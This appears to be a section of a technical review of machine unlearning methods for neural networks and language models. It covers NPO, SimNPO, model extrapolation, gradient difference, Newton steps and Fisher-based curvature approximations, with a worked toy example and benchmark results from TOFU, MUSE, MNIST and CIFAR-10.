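Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts direct preference optimization, a technique for training language models on human judgements. That technique uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. It rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the original model and for lowering that of the rejected one. A forget example provides only a response to reject. Dropping the preferred response from the formula leaves

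L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β),

where r is the probability that the current model gives the whole answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The constant β controls how soon the method slows down. The loss approaches zero as r approaches zero and can go no lower, whereas the quantity that plain ascent minimises, log p, has no floor.

By the chain rule, the gradient is

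∇L_NPO = average of w · ∇log p, with w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

Plain gradient ascent has the same gradient with w fixed at 1. NPO also starts at w = 1, because r = 1 before any unlearning, but w then falls as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1 and r = 10⁻¹⁰, r^β is 0.1 and w is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. Because r covers the whole answer, a 20-token answer reaches this ratio when the probability of each token drops only to about a third of its original value. As β approaches zero, w approaches 1 for every r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

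A simplified calculation shows how much this slows the divergence. Let u be the amount by which the log-probability of an answer has fallen, so r = e⁻ᵘ. Suppose that plain ascent increases u by η at every step, which gives u = ηt. Under NPO the rate is 2η/(1 + e^(βu)), and integrating gives

u + (e^(βu) − 1)/β = 2ηt.

For large t, u grows roughly as the logarithm of t. With β = 0.1, NPO has lowered the log-probability by about 29 when ascent has lowered it by 100, and by about 76 when ascent has lowered it by 10,000.

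Zhang and colleagues proved the same contrast for logistic regression, with linear growth for ascent and logarithmic growth for NPO. The proof requires at least as many weights as forget examples, and inputs nearly at right angles to one another. Forget sets of similar documents would violate the second condition, and the proof does not cover neural networks.

On the ten-point example, with η = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the two methods take the same first step and then separate:

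| Updates | θ under gradient ascent | θ under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 3 | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| 5 | −3.49 | −0.40 |
| 100 | about −124,000 | about −3.1 |

NPO also moves θ past the retrained model's value of 1, and after 100 steps θ is further from 1 than it was in the original model. NPO's formula contains the original model but not the retrained one, so nothing in it makes θ stop at 1. But θ moves slowly enough that the stopping time matters much less than it does for gradient ascent.

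The TOFU results follow this pattern. On the task of forgetting 5% of the authors, only the NPO-based methods exceeded a forget quality of 0.05, and their scores levelled off without collapsing. General performance was harder to protect. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* that NPO's utility score on the same task fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They attribute this partly to NPO treating every word in an answer as something to forget, including ordinary words such as "the". When they restricted NPO to the sensitive words, utility still fell by 74%.

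*Crossing the Margin Cliff* suggests that NPO can also stop too soon. Because the whole answer shares one weight, strongly suppressing a single token switches off the gradient for all the others. In tests of 14 methods on three model sizes, the correct token's lead over the best alternative stayed above the retrained model's in 41 of 42 cases. This lead was measured at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. The fading weight can't be the whole explanation, since some of the 14 methods have gradients that never fade.

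In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced other weaknesses of NPO to its comparison with the original model. Every example starts at r = 1, so all the weights are close to 1 during the first pass, and NPO damages the model early on much as plain ascent would. It also unlearned short answers less well than long ones, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 on the longer. Their variant, SimNPO, removes the original model from the formula and replaces r with the answer's probability raised to the power 1/n, where n is its length in tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The gradient weight also gains a factor of 1/n, so short answers get a larger share of the update. On TOFU with a 5% forget set and a retain term, SimNPO raised forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99 and left utility about the same. However, SimNPO's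 forget loss has nothing to keep the model near the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO's utility dropped sharply even with a retain term.

A loss can also have a built-in stopping point. *BLADE* (2026) raises the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, until it reaches a set fraction of the maximum. Beyond that threshold the gradient is exactly zero, so the loss doesn't keep changing the model indefinitely. However, someone still has to choose the threshold, and a retrained model's uncertainty varies between examples.

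### Memorising in order to forget

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid ascent altogether. Their method, model extrapolation (MOX), has two stages:

1. Starting from the original model, train with ordinary descent to lower the loss on the forget set even further. A KL penalty keeps the predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. The result is a memorisation model, θ_mem.
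2. Move the original weights in the opposite direction: θ_forget = θ_original + α(θ_original − θ_mem).

The number α, 4 by default, sets how far to go. The second stage is a single subtraction and takes almost no computation.

The gradient's dependence on p, which makes ascent unstable, makes descent stable. As the model memorises the forget set, p approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks, so θ_mem settles. Huang and colleagues prove that this stage converges without collapse, under standard assumptions about the smoothness and shape of the loss. Their theorem does not cover the extrapolated model, which is the one a developer would use.

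In the ten-point example, without the KL penalty, one descent step on the forget point takes θ from 2 to 2.9. Extrapolating with α = 1 then gives 1.1, the same as one step of ascent. With longer training, θ_mem settles at 11 and the forget model at 2 − 9α. The run no longer diverges, but the result still depends on α, so one has to choose how far to extrapolate instead of when to stop. Setting α to 1/9 gives the retrained model, while α = 4 gives −34.

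The experiments support part of the claim that ascent is unnecessary. The clearest gain is on MUSE, which tests whether a model has forgotten news articles. The table compares four of the models, and the goal is to match the retrained model's scores.

| Model | Verbatim recall of forget set | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
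| Extrapolation, α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
| Extrapolation, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model, while extrapolation kept its other knowledge intact. A fairer comparison is with gradient ascent plus a KL penalty, which scored 27.4 on verbatim recall and 44.8 on retained knowledge. Extrapolation at α = 1 scored almost the same on verbatim recall, 27.7, but higher on retained knowledge, 55.6. Huang and colleagues count lower recall as better, which favours large values of α. However, α = 2 comes much closer to matching the retrained model than their default of 4.

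The TOFU results are weaker. The best version reached a forget quality of 0.068, just above the 0.05 threshold and far below the retrained model's 1.0. Ascent scored only 0.014, but its utility barely changed, so it did not collapse in this comparison. It did collapse in a separate run with a 5% forget set, where extrapolation stayed stable. When Huang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, their method did about as well as plain ascent. The average probability of the forgotten answers was 0.77 with their method and 0.78 with ascent, and that of the retained answers was 0.95 and 0.94. Most of the method's small advantage on this benchmark seems to come from the penalty on the retain set.

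Huang and colleagues also compared the directions in which the methods move the weights. Extrapolation moved them in a direction similar to NPO's, and memorisation moved them in almost the opposite direction. This suggests that a developer who avoids the ascent loop still moves the weights in much the same direction. One variant of the method uses ascent during the memorisation stage, maximising the loss on a replacement answer in order to steer the final model towards it. This loss also has no upper limit.

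*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) keeps ascent but makes it gentler by alternating it with ordinary training on the retain set and using a smaller learning rate for the forget set. Training on the retain set alone would also make the model forget the forget-set examples over time, but the explicit ascent step made forgetting more effective in the paper's ablation tests.

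## Gradient ascent with a retain term, and why it can still miss the retrained model

Gradient difference adds descent on the retain set to gradient ascent. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, write the objective to minimise as

R(θ) − ρF(θ).

R is the total loss on the retain set and F is the total loss on the forget set, each divided by n, the number of examples in the full data set. R also includes any penalty on large weights. ρ sets the strength of the ascent.

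Training on all the data minimises R + F, which corresponds to ρ = −1. Deleting the forget set means raising ρ to 0, which leaves only R, and the retrained model minimises R. A positive ρ goes further and rewards the model for getting the forget set wrong. The minimum then coincides with the retrained model only in special cases, such as when the retrained model already fits the forget set perfectly.

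On the ten-point example, the derivative of the objective is zero where 9(θ − 1) = ρ(θ − 11), which gives

θ = (9 − 11ρ)/(9 − ρ).

| ρ | θ at the minimum | KL divergence from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| 5 | −11.5 | 78 |
| 9 or more | no minimum | – |

The original model, θ = 2, has a divergence of 0.5, so gradient difference with ρ = 1 ends farther from the retrained model than it started. With ρ = 9/11, or about 0.82, it ends as far away as it started. At ρ = 9 the curvature of the forget term cancels that of the retain term, and the objective has no minimum.

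Implementations often average the loss over each set separately and weight the two averages equally. This sets ρ to the size of the retain set divided by that of the forget set, which is 9 in the ten-point example and 99 when the forget set is 1% of the data. Using a smaller learning rate for ascent, as in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, may not make ρ small enough. With separate averages, an ascent rate one tenth of the descent rate gives ρ = 0.9 in the ten-point example, which is past the break-even point.

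Setting ρ to 0 usually doesn't solve the problem for a large network, because it fits its training data almost perfectly. The retain gradient is then close to zero at the original model, so descent on the retain set barely changes the weights. The original and retrained models both have a very low retain loss, so minimising R alone does little to move the weights from one to the other. The ascent term does move the weights, but not towards the retrained model.

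*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) analyses how the two terms interact through the dot product of their gradients. A descent step on the retain set with learning rate η changes the forget loss by about −η∇F·∇R. If the gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and this step undoes some of the forgetting. At θ = 2 in the ten-point example, the gradients have opposite signs, so descent on the retain set also raises the forget loss. Below θ = 1 they have the same sign, and the two terms push θ in opposite directions until they balance.

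With ρ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, θ reaches 1.005 after seven steps and then continues towards −0.25. Stopping at the seventh step would give almost exactly the retrained model. In one dimension the path has to pass through the retrained model, but with millions of weights it can miss it altogether.

### Most runs barely move or break the model

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested gradient difference and plain ascent on ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used nine forget sets, each containing 10 to 500 of the 50,000 training images. Three sets were random. The other six contained images that scored highly on the main patterns of influence between training examples, so removing them should affect the model in a consistent direction.

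They tried 48 combinations of settings for gradient difference and 35 for plain ascent. For each combination, they compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones using KLoM, the example-by-example comparison of outputs. They reported results for every combination, not only the best.

Most runs either stayed close to the original model or broke it. On one set of highly influential images, no run showed signs of unlearning. On random images, some plain ascent runs moved closer to the retrained models on the forget set but did significant damage on other data. The best results came from a set based on the second-strongest pattern of influence, where some gradient-difference runs matched the retrained models better without breaking the model. These runs used about 25% as much compute as retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

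When there were only ten random images to forget, even some plain ascent runs seemed to succeed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because finding those runs requires choosing the learning rate and stopping time after comparing the runs with retrained models, which a developer wouldn't have.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses gradient difference to try to remove some arithmetic skills from a language model while keeping others. Its sweep of learning rates shows that the usable range can be narrow.

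| Learning rate | Accuracy on retained skills | Accuracy on skills to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 0.000007 | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.000008 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.00001 | 74.8% | 0% |
| 0.00002 | 18.3% | 0% |
| 0.00003 | 80.3% | 28.0% |

Raising the learning rate by one seventh took the model from almost no forgetting to almost complete forgetting. The highest rate in the table did less damage than the one before it, so the effect is not monotonic. A developer can't raise the rate until the skill disappears and assume that other skills will decline gradually.

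### Correlated data can reverse the direction

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute these failures to correlations between the forget and retain sets. To show the mechanism, they analysed a form of logistic regression, a linear classifier, with an exponential loss and a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² on the weights. In the simplest case, the examples fall into separate groups, and each group depends on a single weight w. Suppose that r retain examples and f forget examples belong to one group. Each of the three solutions then satisfies

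w = c·e⁻ʷ,

where a larger c gives a larger w. The solutions differ only in c:

- For the original model, c = (r + f)/(λ|D|).
- For the retrained model, c = r/(λ|R|).
- For gradient difference with equally weighted averages, c = (r/|R| − f/|F|)/λ.

Suppose there are 90 retain examples and 10 forget examples, with λ = 0.01, and one group contains 20 retain examples and one forget example. Deletion raises the group's share of the data from 21% to 22.2%, so retraining raises w from 2.24 to 2.28. Gradient difference instead lowers w to 1.87, because ascent on the group's forget example weakens the pattern it shares with the 20 retain examples. This leaves w about ten times as far from the retrained value as it was originally. Early stopping can't help, because the first step already lowers w.

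The proof covers groups whose share of the forget set lies between a lower limit and their share of the retain set. In this case, a single example is enough to exceed the lower limit. If the two shares are equal, deletion doesn't change w, but gradient difference drives it to zero. If the group's share of the forget set is sufficiently larger, the objective has no minimum. Alternating ascent and descent steps adds a correction that can prevent divergence, but it doesn't fix the direction. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also found reversals when two groups overlap only partly.

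The reversal occurs when developers average the loss over the remaining examples and keep the penalty λ fixed, as they commonly do. Zhao and colleagues instead keep dividing by the original n. With the same numbers, their convention puts the retrained weight at about 2.21, slightly below the original. Gradient difference then starts in the right direction but goes far past the retrained weight, so the overshoot is a more general problem than the reversal.

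Further training on the retain set can't always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small nonlinear classifier with data at four positions:

| Position | Label | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negative | 5 |
| 1 | Positive | 4 |
| 3 | Negative | 1 |
| 4 | Positive | 4 |

The task is to forget two of the four copies at position 4. The retrained model classifies 11 of the 12 remaining examples correctly and misses only the one at position 3. Under gradient difference, the gradients from the two forgotten copies cancel those from the two retained copies, so the classifier fits position 3 instead and misclassifies both retained copies at position 4. This is a local minimum, and fine-tuning on the retain set doesn't escape it.

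A weaker ascent term would avoid this particular failure, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that a similar counterexample exists for any weighting. At a tenth of the ascent strength, however, cancelling two retained copies would take 20 forgotten ones. A small ρ therefore makes this kind of failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### A formula for the gap

Zhao and colleagues derived an exact formula for how far gradient difference ends up from the retrained model in linear regression. They measured the gap in outputs rather than in loss or weights.

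Let the rows of X_r and X_f be the retain and forget inputs. The Hessian of the retain objective is

H_r = (1/n)X_rᵀX_r + λI.

For any inputs X_a on which to compare the models, they define a leverage matrix

K_af = X_a H_r⁻¹ X_fᵀ.

It gives the change in outputs on X_a when training pushes on the forget examples. The gap between gradient difference and the retrained model is then

(ρ/n) · K_af · (I − (ρ/n)K_ff)⁻¹ · e,

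where e lists the retrained model's errors on the forget set, prediction minus label. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The inverse amplifies the errors, and K_af carries the result over to the outputs on X_a. Two versions of the leverage matrix matter most:

- **Forget self-leverage**, K_ff = X_f H_r⁻¹ X_fᵀ, measures how distinctive the forget examples are once the model has learned from the retain set. It is high for an example unlike the retained data, because few other examples hold the model in place there. It controls the amplification.
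- **Retain cross-leverage**, K_rf = X_r H_r⁻¹ X_fᵀ, measures how much pushing on the forget examples disturbs the outputs on retained ones.

In the ten-point example, every input is 1 and H_r is 0.9, so every entry of both matrices is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The retrained model's error on the forget point is 1 − 11 = −10. With ρ = 1, the formula gives (1/9) × (9/8) × (−10) = −1.25, which is the change from θ = 1 to θ = −0.25.

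The formula holds only if

(ρ/n) · λ_max(K_ff) < 1,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, the strongest amplification in any direction. On the example this means ρ < 9, the same limit as before. The amplification grows without bound as ρ approaches it.

NPO and SimNPO weight each forget example in the formula, which can shrink the gap but doesn't generally remove it. Plain ascent has no retain term to keep it near the retrained model. Its gap includes the retrained model's entire output with a minus sign, so the gap is typically as large as the outputs.

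A developer can compute the gap without retraining, because the retrained model's errors follow from those of the original model, e₊:

e = (I + (1/n)K_ff)e₊.

In the example, −9 × (1 + 1/9) = −10. But the same quantities can also be used to compute the retrained model. A Newton step adds H_r⁻¹∇F to the original weights, and in linear regression this gives exactly the retrained model. In the example, it changes θ by −0.9/0.9 = −1, from 2 to 1. Anyone who could compute H_r⁻¹ exactly for a linear model would therefore have no reason to use gradient difference.

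The Newton step is exact there because the Hessian of a squared loss is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the curvature changes between the original and retrained models. Zhao and colleagues extend their formula to networks by treating outputs as linear in the weights near the retrained model, so the formula becomes an approximation.

### Testing the formula on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TOFU

Zhao and colleagues first tested whether a model that matches the retrained model's loss also matches its behaviour. They trained a network with 19,090 weights on 4,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and removed 200 of the images at random. They tuned each gradient method until its forget loss was within 10% of the retrained model's. Accuracy on the forget set still ranged from 90.4% to 97.2%, compared with 94.0% for the retrained model. The KL divergence from the retrained model ranged from 0.053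 to 0.106, with gradient difference at 0.057. The Newton step, which has no ρ to tune, had a divergence of 0.077.

In a larger comparison, they set ρ separately for each of 330 forget sets, at 30% of the estimated stability limit. The table shows the typical difference from the retrained model's logits on the forget set.

| Method | Random images | Whole class |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.005 | 0.009 |
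| Gradient difference | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Newton step | 0.455 | 0.728 |

The Newton step did far worse than gradient difference, although its theoretical gap is zero in the linear case. Zhao and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which the experiment doesn't separate: approximate curvature, changes in curvature that the step ignores, and a reference model that had not fully converged.

The comparison strongly favours gradient difference. The average ρ was only about 0.001 for random sets and 0.0007 for whole classes, so the ascent term had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues also produced the reference by training the original model on the retain set for 500 steps, instead of starting from scratch. Gradient difference used the same starting point, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps, so it nearly repeated the procedure that defined the target, with about the same compute.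 SimNPO came closest on whole classes because its forget weights had fallen to around 0.0001, which left almost no ascent.

MNIST is also an easy test for random forget sets. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that it contains so many near-duplicates that the original and retrained models have almost the same outputs on forgotten images, so a method that barely changes the original model can look successful.

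The formula predicted the pattern of the gap well when Zhao and colleagues started from the retrained model and used weak ascent. They tested this on MNIST and on a small network trained on fixed CIFAR-10 features. For gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in logits was 0.89 to 0.98 on the forget set and 0.72 to 0.97 on retained images. The predicted sizes were less accurate, with relative errors of 25% to 84%. For plain ascent, which ended much farther away, the predictions were uninformative.

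These tests only covered weights very close to the retrained model. For random MNIST sets, gradient difference ended 0.0008 from the retrained model in weight space, while the original model was 3.39 away. Zhao and colleagues also ran gradient difference from the original model, as a developer would have to, using one seed and both kinds of forget set. It settled at a different stationary point, and the correlation with the prediction fell to about zero. The formula describes one solution of the objective, but an unlearning run may reach another.

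On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, they estimated leverage for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before unlearning, using an adapter with 5.6 million weights because computing it over all 1.2 billion was infeasible. The scores partly predicted which retained examples unlearning would disturb most, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49. They were worse at predicting which forget examples would end farthest from retraining, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.29, except for NPO with a 1% forget set, where the correlation was zero. Using each example's loss or gradient size worked about as well. None of the scores predicted the size of the gap from retraining.

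One gradient-difference run on TOFU also shows why a single stopping time doesn't suit every example. Zhao and colleagues sorted 200 forget examples by the retrained model's loss and tracked the gap between that loss and the unlearned model's.

| Updates | Gap, quarter with lowest retrained loss | Gap, quarter with highest retrained loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 3.52 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 3.13 |
| 31 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
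| 60 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

Among the checkpoints shown, both groups were closest to the retrained model at update 31 and then moved away. By the end, the examples that were easiest for the retrained model were slightly farther from it than before unlearning, but the hardest ones were still much closer.

### Which models resist unlearning

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, ask when gradient difference can leave the original model's minimum. They approximate the loss around that minimum as a quadratic and assume that every training example has zero gradient there, which is roughly true when a network fits all its data. The ascent term therefore has no gradient to follow at first. Any movement comes from small displacements, which curvature and the random choice of batches can shrink or amplify.

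If the displacements shrink, the weights return to the original minimum and unlearning fails, whereas if they grow without limit, the weights escape it. The outcome depends on coherence, which measures how closely the loss curvature aligns across examples. For each pair of one retain and one forget example, Chang and Khanna take a weighted average of the two Hessians, D_rf. They then build a matrix of the overlaps between these averages. The coherence σ is the largest eigenvalue of that matrix divided by the largest eigenvalue of any single D_rf.

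They prove that the weights escape if

λ_max(D) ≥ √2·σ / (η[(1 − α)n_f√(n_r/B − 1) + αn_r√(n_f/B − 1)]).

D is the average of the pair matrices, η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. The retain and forget sets have n_r and n_f examples, and α is the weight on ascent. Sharp curvature, a high learning rate and small batches make escape easier. High coherence makes it harder, because ascent and descent push along the same directions and largely cancel. In simulations with 50 retain and 50 forget examples, the boundary between escape and return closely matched the theory.

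The analysis predicts that models resist unlearning when they rely on strong patterns shared by many examples. Examples that a model has memorised from features unique to them should be easier to forget, because their curvature overlaps little with that of other examples. Chang and Khanna support this with a theorem about a small network trained on a mixture of shared signal and random noise. But the theorem compares only upper bounds on coherence, which differ by at most a factor of two, so it doesn't prove that coherence itself is higher when the signal is strong.

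In a more direct experiment on CIFAR-10, they added noise to the images so that a ResNet-18 would have to memorise more, then unlearned 10% of the training set. After 400 steps, the forget loss was 1.4 with the least noise, 2.4 with a medium amount and 5.5 with the most. The standard deviations were between 1.3 and 1.9, so only the noisiest case is clearly different.

Chang and Khanna count escape from the original minimum, or a rise in forget loss, as success, without comparing the result with a retrained model. The plain ascent run that took θ to −124,000 in the ten-point example would be a success by this criterion. The formula from Zhao and colleagues suggests that the high self-leverage of distinctive examples makes the model easy to move but also amplifies any overshoot. A memorised example may therefore be easy to forget and still need a smaller ρ. However, the retrained model should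 also have a high loss on such examples, so ascent has farther to go before it overshoots.

### When gradient difference can work

Gradient difference came fairly close to the retrained model on the output tests by Hsu and colleagues, so the results above don't show that it always fails.

A small ρ limits how far the objective's minimum can lie from the retrained model. On the ten-point example, any positive ρ below 0.82 ends closer to the retrained model than the original model was. Zhao and colleagues set ρ from the estimated self-leverage, which kept training stable on all 330 MNIST forget sets without a separate search for each. However, when ρ is very small, unlearning relies mostly on training on the retain set, which can take many steps and may not remove what the original model memorised.

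Some forget sets also have a reasonable stopping target. *Deep Unlearning* (2023), which studies forgetting whole classes, runs gradient difference for 500 steps but switches ascent off whenever accuracy on the forget batch is 10% or lower. This threshold suits a forgotten class, but on a random set it would let ascent go much too far. For a large random set, a developer can instead stop when forget accuracy falls to test accuracy, although this matches the retrained model only on average.

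Gradient difference also does less damage when the forget and retain sets have little in common. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) measures how entangled the two sets are by comparing the spread within each set with the distance between them in the original model's internal representations. Every method it tested did worse when the sets were highly entangled. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) gives an example from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Several methods that removed the class "aquarium fish" also lost accuracy on retained images, particularly those of the four other kinds of fish.

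Developers can reduce entanglement during the original training. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models trained to separate the forget domain from other knowledge to different degrees. In one comparison, the most separated models had about a quarter of the retain damage of the most entangled model for the same rise in forget loss. Separation reduced the damage for all three unlearning methods tested, but the size of the reduction varied widely. Developers have to know during training which domain they may later need to remove, so this approach suits hazardous subjects better than individual deletion requests.

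## Newton steps, Fisher noise and Fisher dampening

Gradient difference takes many small steps and needs a well-chosen ρ because neither of its two terms points toward the retrained model's weights. A Newton step uses the curvature of the retain loss to estimate those weights and moves the model to them in a single update.

### The Newton step

Suppose the retain loss L_r is exactly quadratic. Its value at any new weights θ′ then follows from its gradient and Hessian at the original weights θ:

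L_r(θ′) = L_r(θ) + ∇L_r(θ)ᵀ(θ′ − θ) + ½(θ′ − θ)ᵀH_r(θ′ − θ).

The retrained model sits at the minimum, where the derivative with respect to θ′ is zero:

∇L_r(θ) + H_r(θ′ − θ) = 0.

Solving for θ′ gives the Newton step:

θ′ = θ − H_r⁻¹∇L_r(θ).

In the ten-point example, the average retain loss has a gradient of 2 − 1 = 1 at the original model and a Hessian of 1. The Newton step gives 2 − 1/1 = 1, which is exactly the retrained model. It requires no choice of learning rate or stopping time, and a second step would change nothing because the retain gradient is now zero.

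The same step can use the forget set's gradient instead. Training on all the data ends where the summed gradients of the two sets cancel, so ∇L_r = −∇L_f and

θ′ = θ + H_r⁻¹∇L_f(θ).

In the ten-point example, the forget gradient is −9 and the nine retain points have a total Hessian of 9, so the step is again −9/9 = −1. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, point out that a developer can compute this step without the retain set if they stored the full-data Hessian after training. Subtracting the forget set's Hessian from the full-data Hessian gives the retain set's Hessian, which is 10 − 1 = 9 in this example.

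Written this way, the Newton step is gradient ascent rescaled by curvature. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) proves that the rescaled step matches, to leading order, the change that retraining would make, if the retrained model lies nearby in the same valley of the loss. Plain ascent does not, though the difference only appears with more than one weight. Suppose the forget gradient is 1 on each of two weights, and the retain loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Plain ascent moves both weights equally, while the Newton step moves the first by 0.01 and the second by 1, so it barely changes the weight to which the retain loss is more sensitive.

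The forget gradient can replace the retain gradient only in the first step, because the two cancel only at the original model. At θ = 1 the forget gradient is −10, so using it for a second step would move θ to 1 − 10/9, or about −0.11.

Influence functions, which estimate how the weights would change if one training example counted slightly less, lead to almost the same update. Their standard form uses the Hessian of all the data, which gives 2 − 9/10 = 1.1 on the ten-point example. The error shrinks as the forget set becomes a smaller share of the data. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) notes that influence functions agree well with retraining for linear models but less well for deep networks, whose loss does not have the simple bowl shape assumed in the derivation.

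### What happens when the curvature is wrong

The step divides by the curvature, so an error in the curvature estimate changes how far the weights move. If the estimate is half the true value, the ten-point model moves to 2 − 1/0.5 = 0, which is as far from the retrained model as the original was, with a KL divergence of ½ in both cases. If the estimate is twice the true value, the model moves only halfway to the retrained model, to 1.5.

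Overestimates are also easier to repair. If the developer recomputes the retain gradient and repeats the step, the estimate that is twice the true size halves the remaining distance each time. The estimate that is half the true size makes θ alternate between 0 and 2 forever, and any smaller estimate makes θ diverge.

The loss of a neural network is nearly flat in many directions, where a tiny error in the curvature can produce an enormous step. In some directions the curvature may be negative, which makes a Newton step go uphill. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian. A constant of 1 halves the step in a direction with curvature 1 but shortens it by only about 1% in a direction with curvature 100. The damped step therefore points in a different direction, and *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* warns that it no longer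 equals the change from exact retraining.

Even with an exact Hessian, a Newton step could still miss the retrained model, because the curvature changes along the way. This may partly explain why the Newton step did so poorly in the MNIST comparison by Zhao and colleagues.

Convex models such as logistic regression avoid most of these problems, and the Newton step has guarantees on such models. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes the standard method, which takes one Newton step on the retain loss and then adds Gaussian noise to every weight. The noise hides the small remaining distance to the retrained model.

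Repeated deletions complicate this method. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes developers who may keep a hidden, noise-free model for the next deletion request from those who may not. It computes the Newton steps with conjugate gradients, an algorithm that finds H⁻¹g for a gradient g by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H, without inverting H. According to *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), a more accurate result requires few extra Newton steps. A regularised version needs the fewest steps when the forget set is small or when the original model already predicts the forgotten data well.

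### From the Hessian to the Fisher matrix

For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix for two reasons: the Hessian takes too much computation, and its curvature can be negative. The Fisher matrix is

F = average over inputs x of E[∇log p(y|x) · ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ],

where the expectation is over labels y drawn from the model's own predictions. It needs only first derivatives. Its curvature is never negative, because along any direction it is an average of squares.

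For cross-entropy, the two matrices differ by one term:

H = F + average of Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ.

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, pₖ is its probability, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the logits are linear in the weights, as in logistic regression, their second derivatives are zero and F equals H. In a deep network, F keeps only the part of the curvature known as the Gauss-Newton matrix. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, confirms that the Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices are equal for cross-entropy.

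The extra term also vanishes when the model makes no errors, but then F nearly vanishes too. In a classifier with two classes and one logit, the Fisher value on that logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p = 0.9 and about 0.001 when p = 0.999. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, a Newton step therefore divides a gradient near zero by a curvature near zero, and small errors in either can determine the result.

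Many implementations compute the Fisher with the real labels instead of labels drawn from the model. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) treats the result as a separate matrix, the empirical Fisher. The two can differ a lot. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the squared gradient on the logit is 0.01 for the correct label and 0.81 for the wrong one. The Fisher weights these by the model's probabilities, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is the true curvature. The empirical Fisher uses only the correct label and gives 0.01, so a Newton step that divided by it would be nine times too long.

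### Diagonal and Kronecker-factored versions

The full Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so practical methods store only part of it. The diagonal version keeps one number per weight and discards all interactions between weights. Consider two weights with the Fisher matrix

[1, 0.9; 0.9, 1].

If the Hessian for two weights has 1s on the diagonal and 0.9s off it, the curvature is 1.9 when both weights change by the same amount in the same direction and 0.1 when they change by the same amount in opposite directions. Using only the diagonal gives a curvature of 1 in both cases, so a diagonal Newton step is almost twice as long as it should be in the first case and a tenth as long as it should be in the second.

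Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, keeps much more. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) explains that it treats different layers as independent but preserves correlations within each layer. Inside a layer, the gradient on the weight from input i to output j is aᵢgⱼ, where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output. The exact Fisher entry for two weights is the average of aᵢaₖgⱼgₗ. K-FAC replaces it with

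(average of aᵢaₖ) × (average of gⱼgₗ),

as if inputs and gradients varied independently. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, two matrices with about 524,000 entries in total take the place of one with 69 billion. They are also easy to invert, because the developer can invert each small matrix separately.

K-FAC's independence assumption can give the wrong amount of curvature. EK-FAC corrects this by keeping K-FAC's directions and remeasuring the curvature along each one. According to *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), which uses this family of estimates for language models, the correction takes one more pass over the data.

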